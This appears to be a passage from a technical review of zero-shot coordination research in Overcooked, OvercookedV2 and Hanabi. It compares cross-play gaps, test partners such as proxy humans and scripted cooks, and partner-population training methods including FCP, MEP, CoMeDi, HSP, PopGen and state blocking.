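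The gap between self-play and cross-play scores understates the improvement in cross-play, because self-play scores also rose. In Coordination Ring, the average self-play score rose by 55 points and the cross-play score by 102. If we compare the new cross-play scores with the original self-play scores, state augmentation recovered 86% of the loss in Coordination Ring, 90% in Forced Coordination and 78% in Counter Circuit. By this measure, the conclusion holds in all three layouts.

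The second measure shows how much better the agents play with strangers than before. The remaining gap shows how much they still lose by playing with a stranger instead of a copy of themselves, which is more relevant to whether their conventions conflict.

### What the remaining gap could be

Part of the remaining gap in Coordination Ring comes from differences in skill. About half of the state-augmented agents scored roughly as well in self-play as ordinary agents, while some of the others found faster strategies worth about 300 points. A fast agent may score less with a slow partner even if their conventions are compatible.

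Sriraman and colleagues' definition of a convention allows for differences in skill by comparing a pair's score with the self-play score of the weaker partner. Suppose five agents score 220 in self-play and five score 318, which gives the reported average of 269. If we pair agents from different runs at random, the weaker partner's self-play score averages about 242. The cross-play score of 198 is 44 points below that, compared with 71 points below the overall average. In this example, differences in skill would account for over a third of the remaining gap.

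State coverage may also be incomplete. The researchers stored only every tenth state, and the agents kept changing after each collection. Counter Circuit has more possible states than the other layouts, so ten rounds may not have been enough there. Running more rounds, or more games per round, would show whether the gap keeps shrinking.

The rest could come from conflicting conventions that slow the cooks down without stopping them. Gessler and colleagues point out that when both cooks can see the whole kitchen, each can work out a good plan for the pair from the current state, whatever happened earlier. They then fail only if they choose plans that conflict right away. This can happen when two cooks meet head-on in Coordination Ring, because the kitchen doesn't determine which of them should turn back. Even if they soon get past each other, they lose time whenever they meet this way.

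An agent that knows what to do in every state, like Carroll and colleagues' joint planner, can still lose points by misjudging its partner. State augmentation does not correct this mistake, because the agent always trains with a copy of itself.

These explanations overlap, because different conventions are one of the main reasons agents end up in unfamiliar states. Gessler and colleagues suggest that the original gap in Coordination Ring probably arose because the layout has two equally good strategies, and agents following different ones led each other into states they had not trained in. Their scores fit this account. If half of all pairs had followed the same strategy and the rest had scored nothing, the cross-play average would have been 107, which is close to the actual 96.

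If every agent had learned to walk clockwise, the states would have been familiar and the gap would probably have been small. Broader training also narrows the gap, by teaching agents to keep working after a mismatch. The success of state augmentation therefore shows that agents can often recover from a mismatch in Overcooked, but not that their conventions matched.

Two features of the experiment may have helped the state-augmented agents. They were tested with the same agents whose games had supplied their starting states, so we don't know how well they would do with other partners. They also drew those states from a common pool, and a state can reveal a convention. If most of the stored states showed both cooks heading clockwise, every agent might have learned to continue clockwise, even though they never trained together. Training two groups of ten with separate pools and then pairing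 agents from different groups would test both possibilities.

### The gap depends on how the agents were trained

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, by another team, reports much larger gaps for ordinary self-play agents in the same layouts: 66 points instead of 2 in Cramped Room, 246 instead of 118 in Coordination Ring, and 190 instead of 61 in Forced Coordination.

Both teams used the JaxMARL software library and the same basic learning algorithm, but the agents with the larger gaps had memory, and their training rewarded random behavior only a quarter as strongly. Agents that act more randomly in training visit more states, so the smaller gaps fit the state-coverage explanation. However, neither team varied the reward for randomness alone, so another difference may be responsible.

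This makes it risky to say that a layout does or doesn't test coordination. Gessler and colleagues' results show that agents can work well in Cramped Room with partners they haven't trained with, but agents trained differently can still develop habits that get in each other's way.

The state-blocking study also trained agents with partners that had learned to avoid particular states and so made soup in different ways. This reduced the gap in Coordination Ring to 17, with a cross-play score of 316. Practicing with partners who behaved differently, as well as in different states, may therefore be enough to avoid most of the gap that remained in that kitchen after state augmentation. The same method left a gap of 78 in Counter Circuit, partly because the self-play score there was high, at 246.

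### A kitchen with private information

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that experience with a wider range of states would not be enough to score well. Cooks still make and serve soup, but there are several ingredients and recipes. The game picks a recipe at random and displays it on a sign that only a nearby cook can see. In the experiments, each cook saw only the squares within two steps in any direction. Serving the correct soup earned 20 points, and serving a wrong one lost 20.

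The cooks also started in random positions. If a game always starts the same way and nothing in it is random, a team can succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves, and limiting what the cooks see would make no difference.

The penalty for a wrong soup prevents a different shortcut. With two equally likely recipes, a cook who can reach everything could ignore the partner and make each soup in turn. Half the soups would be right and half wrong, so this strategy would earn 0 on average.

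The new game has three types of layout, each with a simple and a more complex version. In all of them, one cook can see the recipe and the other needs to learn it.

| Type of layout | How an unfamiliar partner can learn the recipe |
|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | A cook can pay to press a button that displays it |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation | The cooks can work out a code during play, using a signal that confirms each correct delivery |
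| Demo Cook | The cook who knows the recipe can put the right ingredient in a pot |

Grounded Coordination is a longer version of the Cat-Dog game. Agents that train together can avoid the penalty for pressing the button by inventing a code, such as leaving an onion on the counter for one recipe and broccoli for the other. A new partner can't know this code, but can read the display if someone presses the button.

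The Test-Time Protocol Formation layouts have no button to fall back on, so no fixed policy works with every partner. An agent that adapts well should still lose few points. As an illustration, suppose a partner sticks to one of two opposite codes. The agent guesses the code, makes a soup and learns from the result whether it guessed right. Half the time the guess is wrong and the first soup scores −20 instead of 20, so the agent loses 20 points on average, plus any wasted time. By comparison, teams that trained together averaged 145 points in the simple version.

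### Scores in OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents with each method. The table gives self-play scores for ordinary agents and cross-play scores for three methods. The Other-Play agents trained with the two recipe ingredients randomly swapped.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | State-augmented cross-play | Other-Play cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 |
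| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 |
| Demo Cook Wide | About 180 | 40 | 60 | 62 |

In the first four layouts, the ordinary agents scored below zero with partners they had not trained with, which is worse than they would have scored by standing still. Gessler and colleagues saw agents stop working or keep delivering the wrong soup in these games. The agents had learned conventions that their new partners did not share.

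State augmentation did little in those four layouts. It raised the average score in three of them, but scores varied so widely between pairs that the smaller differences may be due to chance. Agents that had trained in many more states still lost points with partners they had not trained with. This is the best evidence that OvercookedV2 contains a problem that state coverage cannot solve.

Other-Play brought the cross-play averages closer to zero but not much above it. It also lowered self-play scores in every layout, by up to 43 points. The swapping did not rule out codes based on positions or movements. An agent trained with a varied population of partners had the highest cross-play average in each of the first four layouts, but that average never exceeded 46.

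In the simple version of Demo Cook, state augmentation reduced the gap from 138 to 54, leaving 39% of it. That is a smaller share than in Coordination Ring, even though Gessler and colleagues use the original kitchens to show the effect of poor state coverage and the new Demo Cook layouts to test coordination. This is probably because Demo Cook resembles the Button Game. An ingredient in the pot reveals the recipe no matter who put it there, so an agent with enough experience can learn to infer the recipe from it.

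A 2026 experiment also suggests that poor generalization causes some of the loss in Demo Cook Simple. Ordinary self-play agents averaged 36 points with strangers there in the original experiment, but 104 in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, which centered each agent's view on the agent. This makes it easier for an agent to apply what it learned in one position to another. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the viewpoint may not explain the whole difference.

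The agents that shared attention maps in that experiment had limited opportunities to use them. The two cooks' fields of view overlapped in only 262 of 400 timesteps, and then by only about 11 squares. The researchers did not test the method in the Grounded Coordination or Test-Time layouts, where strangers had done worst.

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined whether popular cooperative games require agents to deal with hidden information. They trained standard agents on 37 tasks, including some from both versions of Overcooked. One test compared agents with memory to agents that reacted only to what they could currently see. Another measured how much an agent's private history helped predict its partner's next action, beyond what the partner's own history revealed.

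Memory was necessary for high scores in only 43% of the tasks. Tessera and colleagues report that their measurements do support the redesign of Overcooked, because they can separate the effects of information hidden in the kitchen from those of information that only a teammate has. However, the measurements come from agents that trained together, so they can show that a layout contains private information that affects what the agents do, but not whether agents that haven't trained together can communicate it.

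Gessler and colleagues limit their criticism of the original game to zero-shot coordination between agents trained with the same method. They accept that the game has been a challenging test of ad hoc teamwork, where partners differ more in skill and strategy and so create more unfamiliar states. Human partners also vary in this way and may leave the kitchen in states that none of the ten agents produced, but the researchers did not test their state-augmented agents with people.

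## What cross-play, imitation models and people each measure

An agent can do well with one kind of test partner and badly with another. In *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025), an agent trained with HSP (hidden-utility self-play) averaged 160 points in Counter Circuit with a proxy human, 41 with people and 0 with a scripted cook who kept passing it onions. Studies often compare HSP with FCP (fictitious co-play), MEP (maximum entropy population-based training) and COLE (cooperative open-ended learning). All four train an agent with a varied population of partners.

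### Separately trained copies

The easiest way to get test partners is to run the same training program again with a new seed. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) calculates a method's cross-play score by pairing agents from two runs of the method and averaging over which run fills which role. In cross-play between methods, the two runs come from different methods.

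A high score within one method means that its runs are compatible with each other, which can happen merely because they all settled on the same convention. For example, in the matching game with eight actions and 20 rounds, a quirk in method X could make every run end on "always 3", while method Y produces wait-or-move players.

| | Self-play | Cross-play within the method | With fixed partners spread evenly over the eight conventions |
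|---|---|---|---|
| **Method X** | 20 | 20 | 2.5 |
| **Method Y** | 18.25 | 18.25 | 18.25 |

X scores higher than Y in cross-play, and each method scores the same in self-play as in cross-play. X's agents would work perfectly with each other, but their score of 20 is no evidence that they could work with anyone else.

Agents can end up nearly identical even when researchers reward them for being different. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* measured how differently eight agents trained with the same method acted in the same situations, on a scale where 0 means identical behavior. In the Forced Coordination layout, the two most similar FCP agents, which differed only in their random seeds, were 0.112 apart. MEP adds a reward for variety, but its two most similar agents were 0.005 apart.

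Copies of a program also share its author's choices. Zero-shot coordination is supposed to work between agents whose developers each wrote their own version of a method. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, therefore built 22 versions of Other-Play for the cooperative card game Yokai, varying the neural network and the training settings. They discarded the 11 versions whose agents scored below 5 in self-play. Among the rest, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 with each other, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85.

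Changing only the seed therefore seems a reasonable test for this method in this game. However, a single team wrote all the versions, and versions written by two teams working only from a published description might differ more. The result is also no evidence about partners trained with a different method.

### Agents trained with altered rewards

To get more varied partners, researchers can train agents that want slightly different things. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, built a testing toolkit on this idea. They give each test partner the reward

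r_w(s, a) = r(s, a) + w · φ(s, a)

where r is the ordinary reward, φ records which events occur when the cooks take actions a in state s, and w gives each event a weight. A large negative weight on picking up plates, for example, produces a cook who leaves the plates to someone else. A second agent trains alongside this cook with the ordinary reward, and becomes an approximate best response to it.

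The researchers generated up to 194 candidates and removed any that could not deliver a soup even when paired with their best response. They selected up to 30 test partners from the rest. They wanted the partners to require different skills, so they compared the candidates' best responses instead of the candidates themselves. A cook who never picks up plates and one who never serves may behave differently, but both need a partner who will serve the soup.

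To find a varied selection, the researchers counted the events in each best response's games, put the similarities between these counts in a matrix, and looked for the group whose matrix had the largest determinant. For two best responses with counts scaled to length 1 and a similarity of s, the determinant is 1 − s². It is 0 if the scaled counts are identical and 1 if the responses have no events in common. The researchers also added weaker, earlier versions of the selected partners.

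ZSC-Eval scores an agent by dividing its return with each partner by the return of the best response to that partner. Suppose an agent earns 40 points with a clumsy cook, when the best response earns 50, and 120 points with a skilled cook, when the best response earns 240. Its scores are 0.8 and 0.5, so it falls further short of the best response with the skilled cook, even though it earns more points with that cook. Wang and colleagues found that existing methods also did worse by this measure with the more skilled half of the test partners.

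A high ratio means an agent can handle the preferences the designer thought to include. In the Overcooked version, the weights for moving and for putting things on counters were always zero, so the rewards gave no test partner a preference for walking clockwise or passing onions across a counter, although such habits could arise by chance.

These partners are also more familiar to some agents than to others. HSP uses altered rewards to make its training partners too, and it came first in nearly half of Wang and colleagues' rankings. This similarity may have helped, but HSP also came first with people in one of the two kitchens where the researchers tested agents with people.

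### Scripted partners

A researcher who writes a partner's rules by hand knows which convention the agent has to follow. Biswas and colleagues scripted a partner for Counter Circuit that places onions on the central counter. The agent on the other side only has to pick them up, cook them and serve the soup.

With the scripted cook, MEP averaged 43 points, COLE averaged 36, and HSP and FCP scored nothing. MEP ignored 76% of the hand-overs the cook started, COLE ignored 89%, and HSP and FCP ignored all of them.

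One cook can make soup alone in this kitchen, so the agent that scored 0 could have done better by fetching its own onions. The onions collecting on the counter may have put the agents in unfamiliar states, as in Gessler and colleagues' experiments. The agents failed with this partner, but the test does not show whether the unfamiliar convention or the clutter it created caused the failure.

A high score with a scripted partner would show that an agent can follow one convention. Testing many conventions this way takes a lot of work, and Wang and colleagues point out that good rules are hard to write for more complex games.

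### Proxy humans

Wang and colleagues describe proxy humans as the most widely used test partners. The original ones had little training data, could not learn during a game and sometimes got stuck. The recordings they learned from may also misrepresent the players. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) suggests that the game may have run too fast for people to react to each step. If so, the proxies may have copied delays and mistakes caused by the game's speed.

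Behavior cloning can also blend different people into a partner that resembles none of them. Suppose half of a group always plays A in the matching game and the other half always plays B. A model trained on all their games, without a player's earlier moves as input, will choose A or B at random each round. The table gives illustrative average scores over 20 rounds.

| | With people from the group | With the cloned model |
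|---|---|---|
| **Always A** | 10 | 10 |
| **Copy the partner's last action** | 19.5 | 10 |

Copying does almost twice as well as always playing A when the partners are real people, but the two do equally well when the partner is the model, because the model's past moves don't help predict its next one. A test with such a proxy can therefore miss an agent's ability to recognize a person's convention and adapt to it.

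A proxy score can be too high as well as too low. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) warns that agents trained with a cloned model can exploit the proxy test in ways that don't carry over to people, so its researchers did not use the test for those agents. Carroll and colleagues reduce this problem by testing with a separate model, but that model learned from the same small group of players.

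### Do proxy scores predict scores with people?

Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of test partner with people. They analyzed data from 145 participants, who each played with seven agents in two kitchens. They then ranked five training methods by their scores with people and with the other partners. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one reverses the other.

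Ordinary self-play came last with every kind of partner, which raises all the correlations. The figures in brackets are our own calculations without it.

| Test partners | Agreement with people in Coordination Ring | Agreement with people in Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.9 (0.8) | 1.0 (1.0) |
| Proxy humans | 0.9 (0.8) | 0.6 (0.2) |
| Self-play agents | 0.7 (0.4) | 0.1 (−0.8) |

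Testing with proxy humans ranked the methods as accurately as testing with the ZSC-Eval partners in Coordination Ring. In Counter Circuit, testing with proxy humans correctly ranked self-play last but helped little in ordering the better methods. Five methods are too few for a firm conclusion, since two random orderings of five would have a rank correlation of 0.9 or higher about 4% of the time.

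Biswas and colleagues tested four of the methods with proxies and with a final sample of 31 people. The methods' average scores in Counter Circuit were as follows.

| Method | With proxy humans | With people |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 160 | 41 |
| MEP | 140 | 50 |
| COLE | 100 | 76 |
| FCP | 100 | 23 |

The rank correlation is about −0.1, so the proxy scores did not predict which agent would do best with people. In Forced Coordination it was about 0.6. We calculated both correlations from the reported averages. The researchers may have used different game lengths for the two kinds of partner, so comparing the agents' rankings is safer than comparing their scores.

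The two groups of human participants also produced different rankings. In Counter Circuit, Wang and colleagues found that HSP did best with people, followed by FCP, MEP and COLE, while Biswas and colleagues found the order COLE, MEP, HSP, FCP. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.8.

The human studies may disagree partly because they tested different agents under the same method name. Wang and colleagues used a simplified version of COLE to save computing time. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* tested the version built by COLE's developers and found that it did best with people in Counter Circuit. The samples were also small, and players vary a lot. If human studies disagree this much, no proxy could match all of them, and one study's ranking is weak evidence about a method in general.

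The three kinds of evaluation sometimes agree on a clear winner. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, the new method had the highest average score in cross-play, with proxy humans, and with 73 people.

Tests with people are the most relevant for an agent meant to work with people, but a rigid agent can still score well in them. In Carroll and colleagues' experiment, people made way for agents that did not change course, and those adjustments helped the team's score.

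### Measuring who relies on whom

A shared reward also does not measure each player's contribution. In Counter Circuit, one cook can make every soup while the other stands still, and both receive the full score. Some researchers therefore count each player's share of the tasks. Biswas and colleagues instead counted how often one player's action enabled a later action by the other.

They describe each action by its preconditions, which must be true before a player can take it, and its effects. Player j's action at one time and player i's action at a later time are interdependent if

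effects(a_j) ⊆ preconditions(a_i)

One cook can hand over an onion by putting it on an empty counter for the other to pick up. The hand-over is "constructive" if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the second cook doesn't return it to the first.

Two agents can earn the same score with very different amounts of cooperation. In Counter Circuit self-play, COLE and HSP agents both scored 120, but the COLE agents made about 10 constructive hand-overs per game and the HSP agents made about 2. When people played with the four kinds of agent in this kitchen, the average was between 1 and 2 constructive hand-overs per game. People often started a hand-over by leaving something on a counter, but the agents ignored 70% to 98% of these attempts.

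The correlation between the score and the number of constructive hand-overs was only 0.19 in Counter Circuit but 0.81 in Forced Coordination. The higher correlation is largely due to the kitchen's design, since every soup in Forced Coordination takes four hand-overs. COLE averaged 56.87 points with people in that kitchen, or 2.84 soups, which need 11.4 hand-overs, and the researchers counted 11.37. The other three methods also came within 2% of four hand-overs per soup. Counting constructive hand-overs in Forced Coordination therefore gives almost no information beyond the average score.

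In Counter Circuit, the number of hand-overs adds information, but a low count can have several explanations. One cook may be idle, or both may be making soup efficiently on their own. They may also share a convention that requires no hand-overs, such as walking clockwise. A fuller test would also need each player's share of the work.

More hand-overs do not necessarily make a better team, either. In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues gave FCP, MEP and HSP agents an extra reward for constructive hand-overs during training. The agents made more hand-overs, but scores stayed about the same. The extra practice might still help the agents play with a person who likes to pass onions, but the experiment did not test that.

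### People's own ratings

Participants can report things the score leaves out. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* asked players whether the agent had blocked them, followed their lead, acted consistently and seemed human-like. It also asked whether they trusted it and wanted to play with it again. Eight participants then played with an expert human, which gave the researchers a standard for comparing the agents.

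People often prefer the agents they score well with. Wang and colleagues asked participants to rank the agents after each round and found that these rankings generally agreed with the scores. *CooT* (2025) uses a similar ranking alongside its scores.

*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* found that people in one kitchen rated an MEP agent slightly higher than COLE because the MEP agent always walked counterclockwise, which made it easy to adapt to. The researchers say this predictability gave people a mistaken impression of the agent's contribution and teamwork.

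The warning about using ratings to measure who did the work is reasonable. But people were judging how easy the agent was to play with, and they may have valued its predictability. Predictability helps a partner, so even a rigid agent can be easy to play with if its convention is obvious.

People can also misplace blame when they rate a partner, as they did in Weber and Camerer's merged groups. A person who gives an agent a low rating may be reacting to mismatched conventions. The rating is good evidence that the partnership was frustrating, but not of the cause.

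### The convention gap in Hanabi

A drop in score after a change of partner suggests that the score depended on conventions, but it does not identify them. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measure conventions more directly in Hanabi. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and each hint reveals a color or a rank. Together they build a pile in each color from 1 to 5. The team loses a life when a player plays a card that doesn't fit.

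For each card someone plays, a program calculates the chance that it will fail, using only the hints and the cards the player can see. The convention gap is

average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

Suppose a game has just started and a player learns that one of their cards is red. Three of the ten red cards in the deck are 1s, so if the player can see no other red cards, the card has a 70% chance of failing. If the partners use a color hint to mean "play this card", such plays might fail only 5% of the time. The gap would then be 65 percentage points. (These figures are illustrative.)

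Fukushima and Puphal compared people with agents trained by off-belief learning. Level 1 agents learn to take past actions at face value, and agents at each later level learn to interpret actions using the behavior of the level before. The gap rose from +1.57 percentage points at level 1 to +21.68 at level 5. In 425 games between people, it was +26.16 (95% interval 24.05 to 28.28).

The human gap was larger even though the people scored lower, averaging 18.52 points out of 25 while Level 5 averaged 24.16. They weren't typical players, because they belonged to an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions. Pairs who had rarely played together in the recorded games still had a gap of about 22 points, presumably because they had learned the same system.

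Most of the difference between people and agents came from a few rare situations. The community teaches a move in which a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different card. When players used a color hint in this indirect way, the gap was 61 points for people and 14 for level 5.

A positive gap does not prove that partners share a convention, because a partner who merely tends to hint at playable cards also produces one. To test whether the agents depended on particular conventions, Fukushima and Puphal blocked certain kinds of play and made the agent take its next-best action. They also blocked random plays equally often, because any interruption might lower the score.

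Blocking the most important category of play lowered the score by 0.39 points, but random blocking lowered it by 0.27, so little of the loss came from the convention itself. Blocking the top eight categories one at a time lowered the score by a total of 0.77 points, while blocking all eight at once lowered it by 1.84. The agents could apparently replace a blocked convention with another. For example, when the researchers stopped them from playing a card immediately after a color hint, they often played it a turn later.

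The measurement requires calculating exactly how often players would fail without conventions. This is possible in Hanabi because players have hidden cards and the deck is known. The original Overcooked has no obvious equivalent, since both cooks can see the whole kitchen and there is no single failure rate to predict.

The Hanabi study also tested what behavior cloning preserves by training one model on 1,700 games between people and another on 1,700 level-5 games. The human clone learned the most common convention well. When it played its newest card right after a color hint, the gap was 60 points, compared with 57 for level 5. With indirect color hints, its gap was −6 points, compared with 61 for people. It also did worse than the literal prediction when it played its newest card without a hint, with a gap of −32 points, compared with +49 for people.

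Fukushima and Puphal conclude that cloning keeps frequent conventions and loses rare ones, so a proxy can resemble people overall but lack some of the habits that distinguish them from agents. More data helped in their tests, where the correlation between the clone's pattern of gaps and the original's rose from 0.84 to 0.97 as the number of level-5 games increased from 1,858 to 20,000.

The low gap for indirect hints could come from mismatched conventions, poor imitation, or both. The human clone scored zero in every game with a copy of itself, so the researchers tested it with a level-5 partner, which rarely uses indirect hints. Even a clone that had learned the human convention perfectly would fail if it read an indirect hint into one of this partner's ordinary hints. Pairing the clone with people who use the convention would help to separate the two explanations. The researchers also did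 not test the proxy players used in an existing Hanabi benchmark, which learned from 147,621 human games and then had further training.

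## Training with varied partners and varied kitchens

An agent that has only played with its own copies never needs to learn what to do when a partner plays differently. The obvious remedy is to let it practice with other partners, and most methods do this in two stages. The researchers build a partner population, then train a new agent, the cooperator, to be a best response to it. With K partners, π₁ to π_K, the cooperator π should maximize its average return:

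(1/K) × [J(π, π₁) + J(π, π₂) + … + J(π, π_K)]

The researchers freeze the partners in the second stage, so only the cooperator learns. If the partners kept learning, they could adjust to the cooperator, and the whole group might settle on one convention, as Carroll and colleagues' population agents may have done.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues introduced FCP in 2021, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. It works as follows:

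1. Train several self-play agents with different random seeds.
2. Save copies of each agent from early in training, partway through and at the end.
3. Freeze all the copies and put them in one population.
4. Train the cooperator, drawing its partner from this population.

Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *POPGEN*, ran a small version with four self-play agents and three copies of each, which makes 12 partners.

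Partners trained from different seeds have different conventions, and including their early copies adds different levels of skill. Suppose a half-trained cook puts onions in the pot but rarely collects the soup. A cooperator that has only met finished agents may have learned to leave the soup to its partner, and would then wait while the soup sits in the pot. Practice with the half-trained cook teaches it to collect the soup itself.

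Strouse and colleagues found that people scored higher with FCP than with self-play agents or agents trained with a behavior-cloned model of people, and that they preferred playing with FCP. Because FCP uses no human data, this supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely, that human data helps mainly as a source of variety. Later studies with people give conflicting results on how FCP compares with its successors, as the rankings from Counter Circuit show.

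FCP relies on chance to supply the conventions. In one game studied by Teiletche and colleagues, two agents must meet at one of four equally good landmarks. They trained five populations of four self-play agents and noted which landmark each agent favored. The populations covered 2.8 landmarks on average, and in one population all four agents favored the same landmark.

The researchers describe this as a collapse, but chance alone would produce nearly the same average. If each agent picked a landmark at random, four agents would cover 2.7 of them. It would take about eight agents on average to cover all four, and more if some landmarks were easier to find than others. (These are illustrative calculations.)

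### Making partners differ on purpose

Four methods from 2023 try to produce variety without waiting for chance. MEP trains all the partners together and gives them a bonus for the entropy of their average policy. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices over the available actions. If π̄ is the average of the partners' policies and H is entropy, the reward at each step becomes

r + η H(π̄)

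where η sets the size of the bonus. The table shows how this works for two partners in one round of the matching game. The figures are illustrative.

| The two partners | Average policy | Entropy | Self-play return of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play A | 100% A | 0 | 1 |
| One always plays A, the other always B | 50% A, 50% B | 0.69 | 1 |
| Both toss a coin | 50% A, 50% B | 0.69 | 0.5 |

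The bonus is higher for the second population than for the first, as it should be. But it is the same for two different conventions as for two coin-tossers, so only the ordinary reward is higher for the conventions. In a kitchen, an aimless step often lowers the ordinary reward very little, and a partner can get much of the bonus by wandering. Teiletche and colleagues make a related criticism of such measures: two cooks may take different paths while following the same strategy, such as carrying only onions.

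MEP also changes the second stage by pairing the cooperator more often with partners it does badly with. Under Teiletche and colleagues' settings, if there were four partners, the hardest would appear in 40% of episodes and the easiest in 10%.

LIPO (learning incompatible policies) and CoMeDi look for partners that do badly with one another. CoMeDi, from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, adds partners one at a time. Each new partner π maximizes

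J(π, π) − λ₁ J(π, π\*) + λ₂ J_mixed(π, π\*)

where π\* is the existing partner that π scores highest with. The first two terms reward a policy that works well with itself and badly with everyone already in the population. Suppose the population for the matching game contains only "always A", and λ₁ is 0.25. A second "always A" would rate 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 on these two terms, and "always B" would rate 1.

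In a longer game, a new partner could exploit those terms through sabotage, cooking normally with its own copy but stopping work as soon as it detected an unfamiliar cook. Its cross-play score would be low even though it had not found a new convention. The third term discourages this. An episode starts with the new partner and π\*, switches at a random moment to the new partner and its copy, and counts only the reward after the switch. The new partner loses this reward if it stops working in a kitchen that π\* has left in an unusual state.

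HSP varies the partners' preferences by altering their rewards, while the cooperator keeps the ordinary reward. ZSC-Eval also alters rewards to vary the preferences of its test partners. Self-play tends not to produce cooks with such preferences, because it rewards both agents only for the team's score.

### Generating new partners

A population contains a limited number of partners, and a person may resemble none of them. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* introduces GAMMA, which trains a model to generate more partners. One neural network compresses a recording of a player's game into a short list of numbers, z. Another uses z and the game so far to predict that player's next action. After training, GAMMA draws new values of z at random, and each value makes the second network play in a different style.

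The recordings can come from people or from trained agents. GOAT, a 2026 method, adds adversarial training to steer the generator toward partners that are difficult for the cooperator.

Generated partners can fill gaps between recorded ones. A model trained on cooks who only carry onions and cooks who only carry plates might produce a cook who does some of each. But blending recorded behavior can also produce a partner who follows no convention, like the cloned model that chose A or B at random.

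### Partners written by a language model

In PopGen, a language model describes many kinds of cook that a person might play as, such as an "onion-to-pot master", and then selects a smaller set that is both varied and plausible. It writes a short program for each description. A second model checks the program's play against its description, and a third suggests corrections. The language model gets up to five attempts.

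The programs do not always follow their descriptions. In Overcooked, 41% of test games matched the description after the first attempt and 63% after the best one. Teiletche and colleagues also had the language model write a reward function for each description and trained an agent on it. Even the best attempt matched the description in only 41% of games. Averaged over their games, producing a partner this way took 48 minutes, compared with eight seconds for a program.

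The researchers trained cooperators with four PopGen partners each and tested them with four scripted cooks in a single large kitchen. In this version of the game, someone has to start the pot after filling it. Cooks also earn points for intermediate steps, so a team can earn a small score without delivering a soup. The table gives average team rewards over five runs. The "self-play population" cooperator trained with the final copies of four self-play agents.

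| Scripted partner | Self-play population | FCP | MEP | CoMeDi | PopGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fills the pot | 12 | 12 | 17 | 11 | 36 |
| Fills and starts the pot | 242 | 150 | 113 | 81 | 341 |
| Fetches plates and serves | 0 | 0 | 2 | 141 | 53 |
| Waits for soup, then serves | 0 | 0 | 2 | 112 | 53 |
| **Average** | 63 | 41 | 34 | 86 | 121 |

When the partner only fetched plates and served, the self-play cooperator put no onions in the pot, so there was no soup to deliver. PopGen's cooperator did the cooking for this partner, adding about five onions and starting the pot almost as often. When the partner filled and started the pot, PopGen's cooperator handled almost no onions and served about eight soups.

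CoMeDi did better than PopGen with both of the partners who only served. It put in about three onions for each pot it started, whereas PopGen's cooperator put in about one, which may explain much of the difference in reward. PopGen's results also varied widely. With each cooperator's lowest-scoring partner, it averaged 31 points, with a standard deviation of 45 across the five runs.

The self-play cooperator's failure looks more like a missing skill than a mismatched convention. Its training partners spent 80% of their task actions fetching onions and putting them in pots, so it had little reason to learn either task. But those partners also played poorly. When the researchers paired each of the 20 self-play agents with a copy of itself, serving rounded to 0% of the pair's task actions. Self-play agents in other studies deliver around a dozen soups per game, so a better-trained population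 might have done better here.

Training with more kinds of partner did help. Teiletche and colleagues kept the population at eight but varied how many distinct behaviors it contained. With one or two behaviors, every cooperator scored about zero with at least one scripted cook. With three or more, the average score with the hardest cook rose to as much as 39.

The test suits PopGen in one respect, because PopGen tends to describe cooks by the tasks they do, and the four scripted cooks differ in their tasks. Although the language models never saw these cooks, the test does not include partners who do the same tasks but walk in opposite directions. The researchers did not test PopGen with people.

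### Blocking parts of the kitchen

State blocking also creates different ways of making soup, but without descriptions or a separate population. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* trains a single partner network and tells it which states to avoid in each episode. The partner's reward is

r − α Σ 1/(d + ε)

where d is the distance between the current state and a blocked one, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The sum covers all the blocked states. A cook who loses points for standing in one part of the ring, for example, has to find another way to move the onions.

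Blocking some states hurts the team more than blocking others. A partner that cannot pick up a plate, for example, cannot finish a soup. The method therefore estimates how much expected return the team would lose if each state were blocked, and over training it learns to block states with higher losses less often. By the end of training, the chance of choosing a state to block is proportional to e^(−loss), so a state whose loss is two units greater than another's would be chosen about a seventh as often.

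The cooperator trains alongside this partner but never learns which states are blocked, and it receives the ordinary reward. In half of its episodes, it plays with a copy of itself. In Counter Circuit, the full method averaged 168 points in cross-play, compared with 69 without the copies and 38 without the blocked partners.

State blocking also did well in a game where agents have little to learn besides which convention to use. Four agents start together and have to reach four different destinations, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. State blocking scored 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play. The next-best method, FCP, scored 987 in self-play but only 236 in cross-play.

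The state-blocking agents also scored highest with partners from other training methods, so it is less likely that their cross-play scores came from all the runs settling on the same convention.

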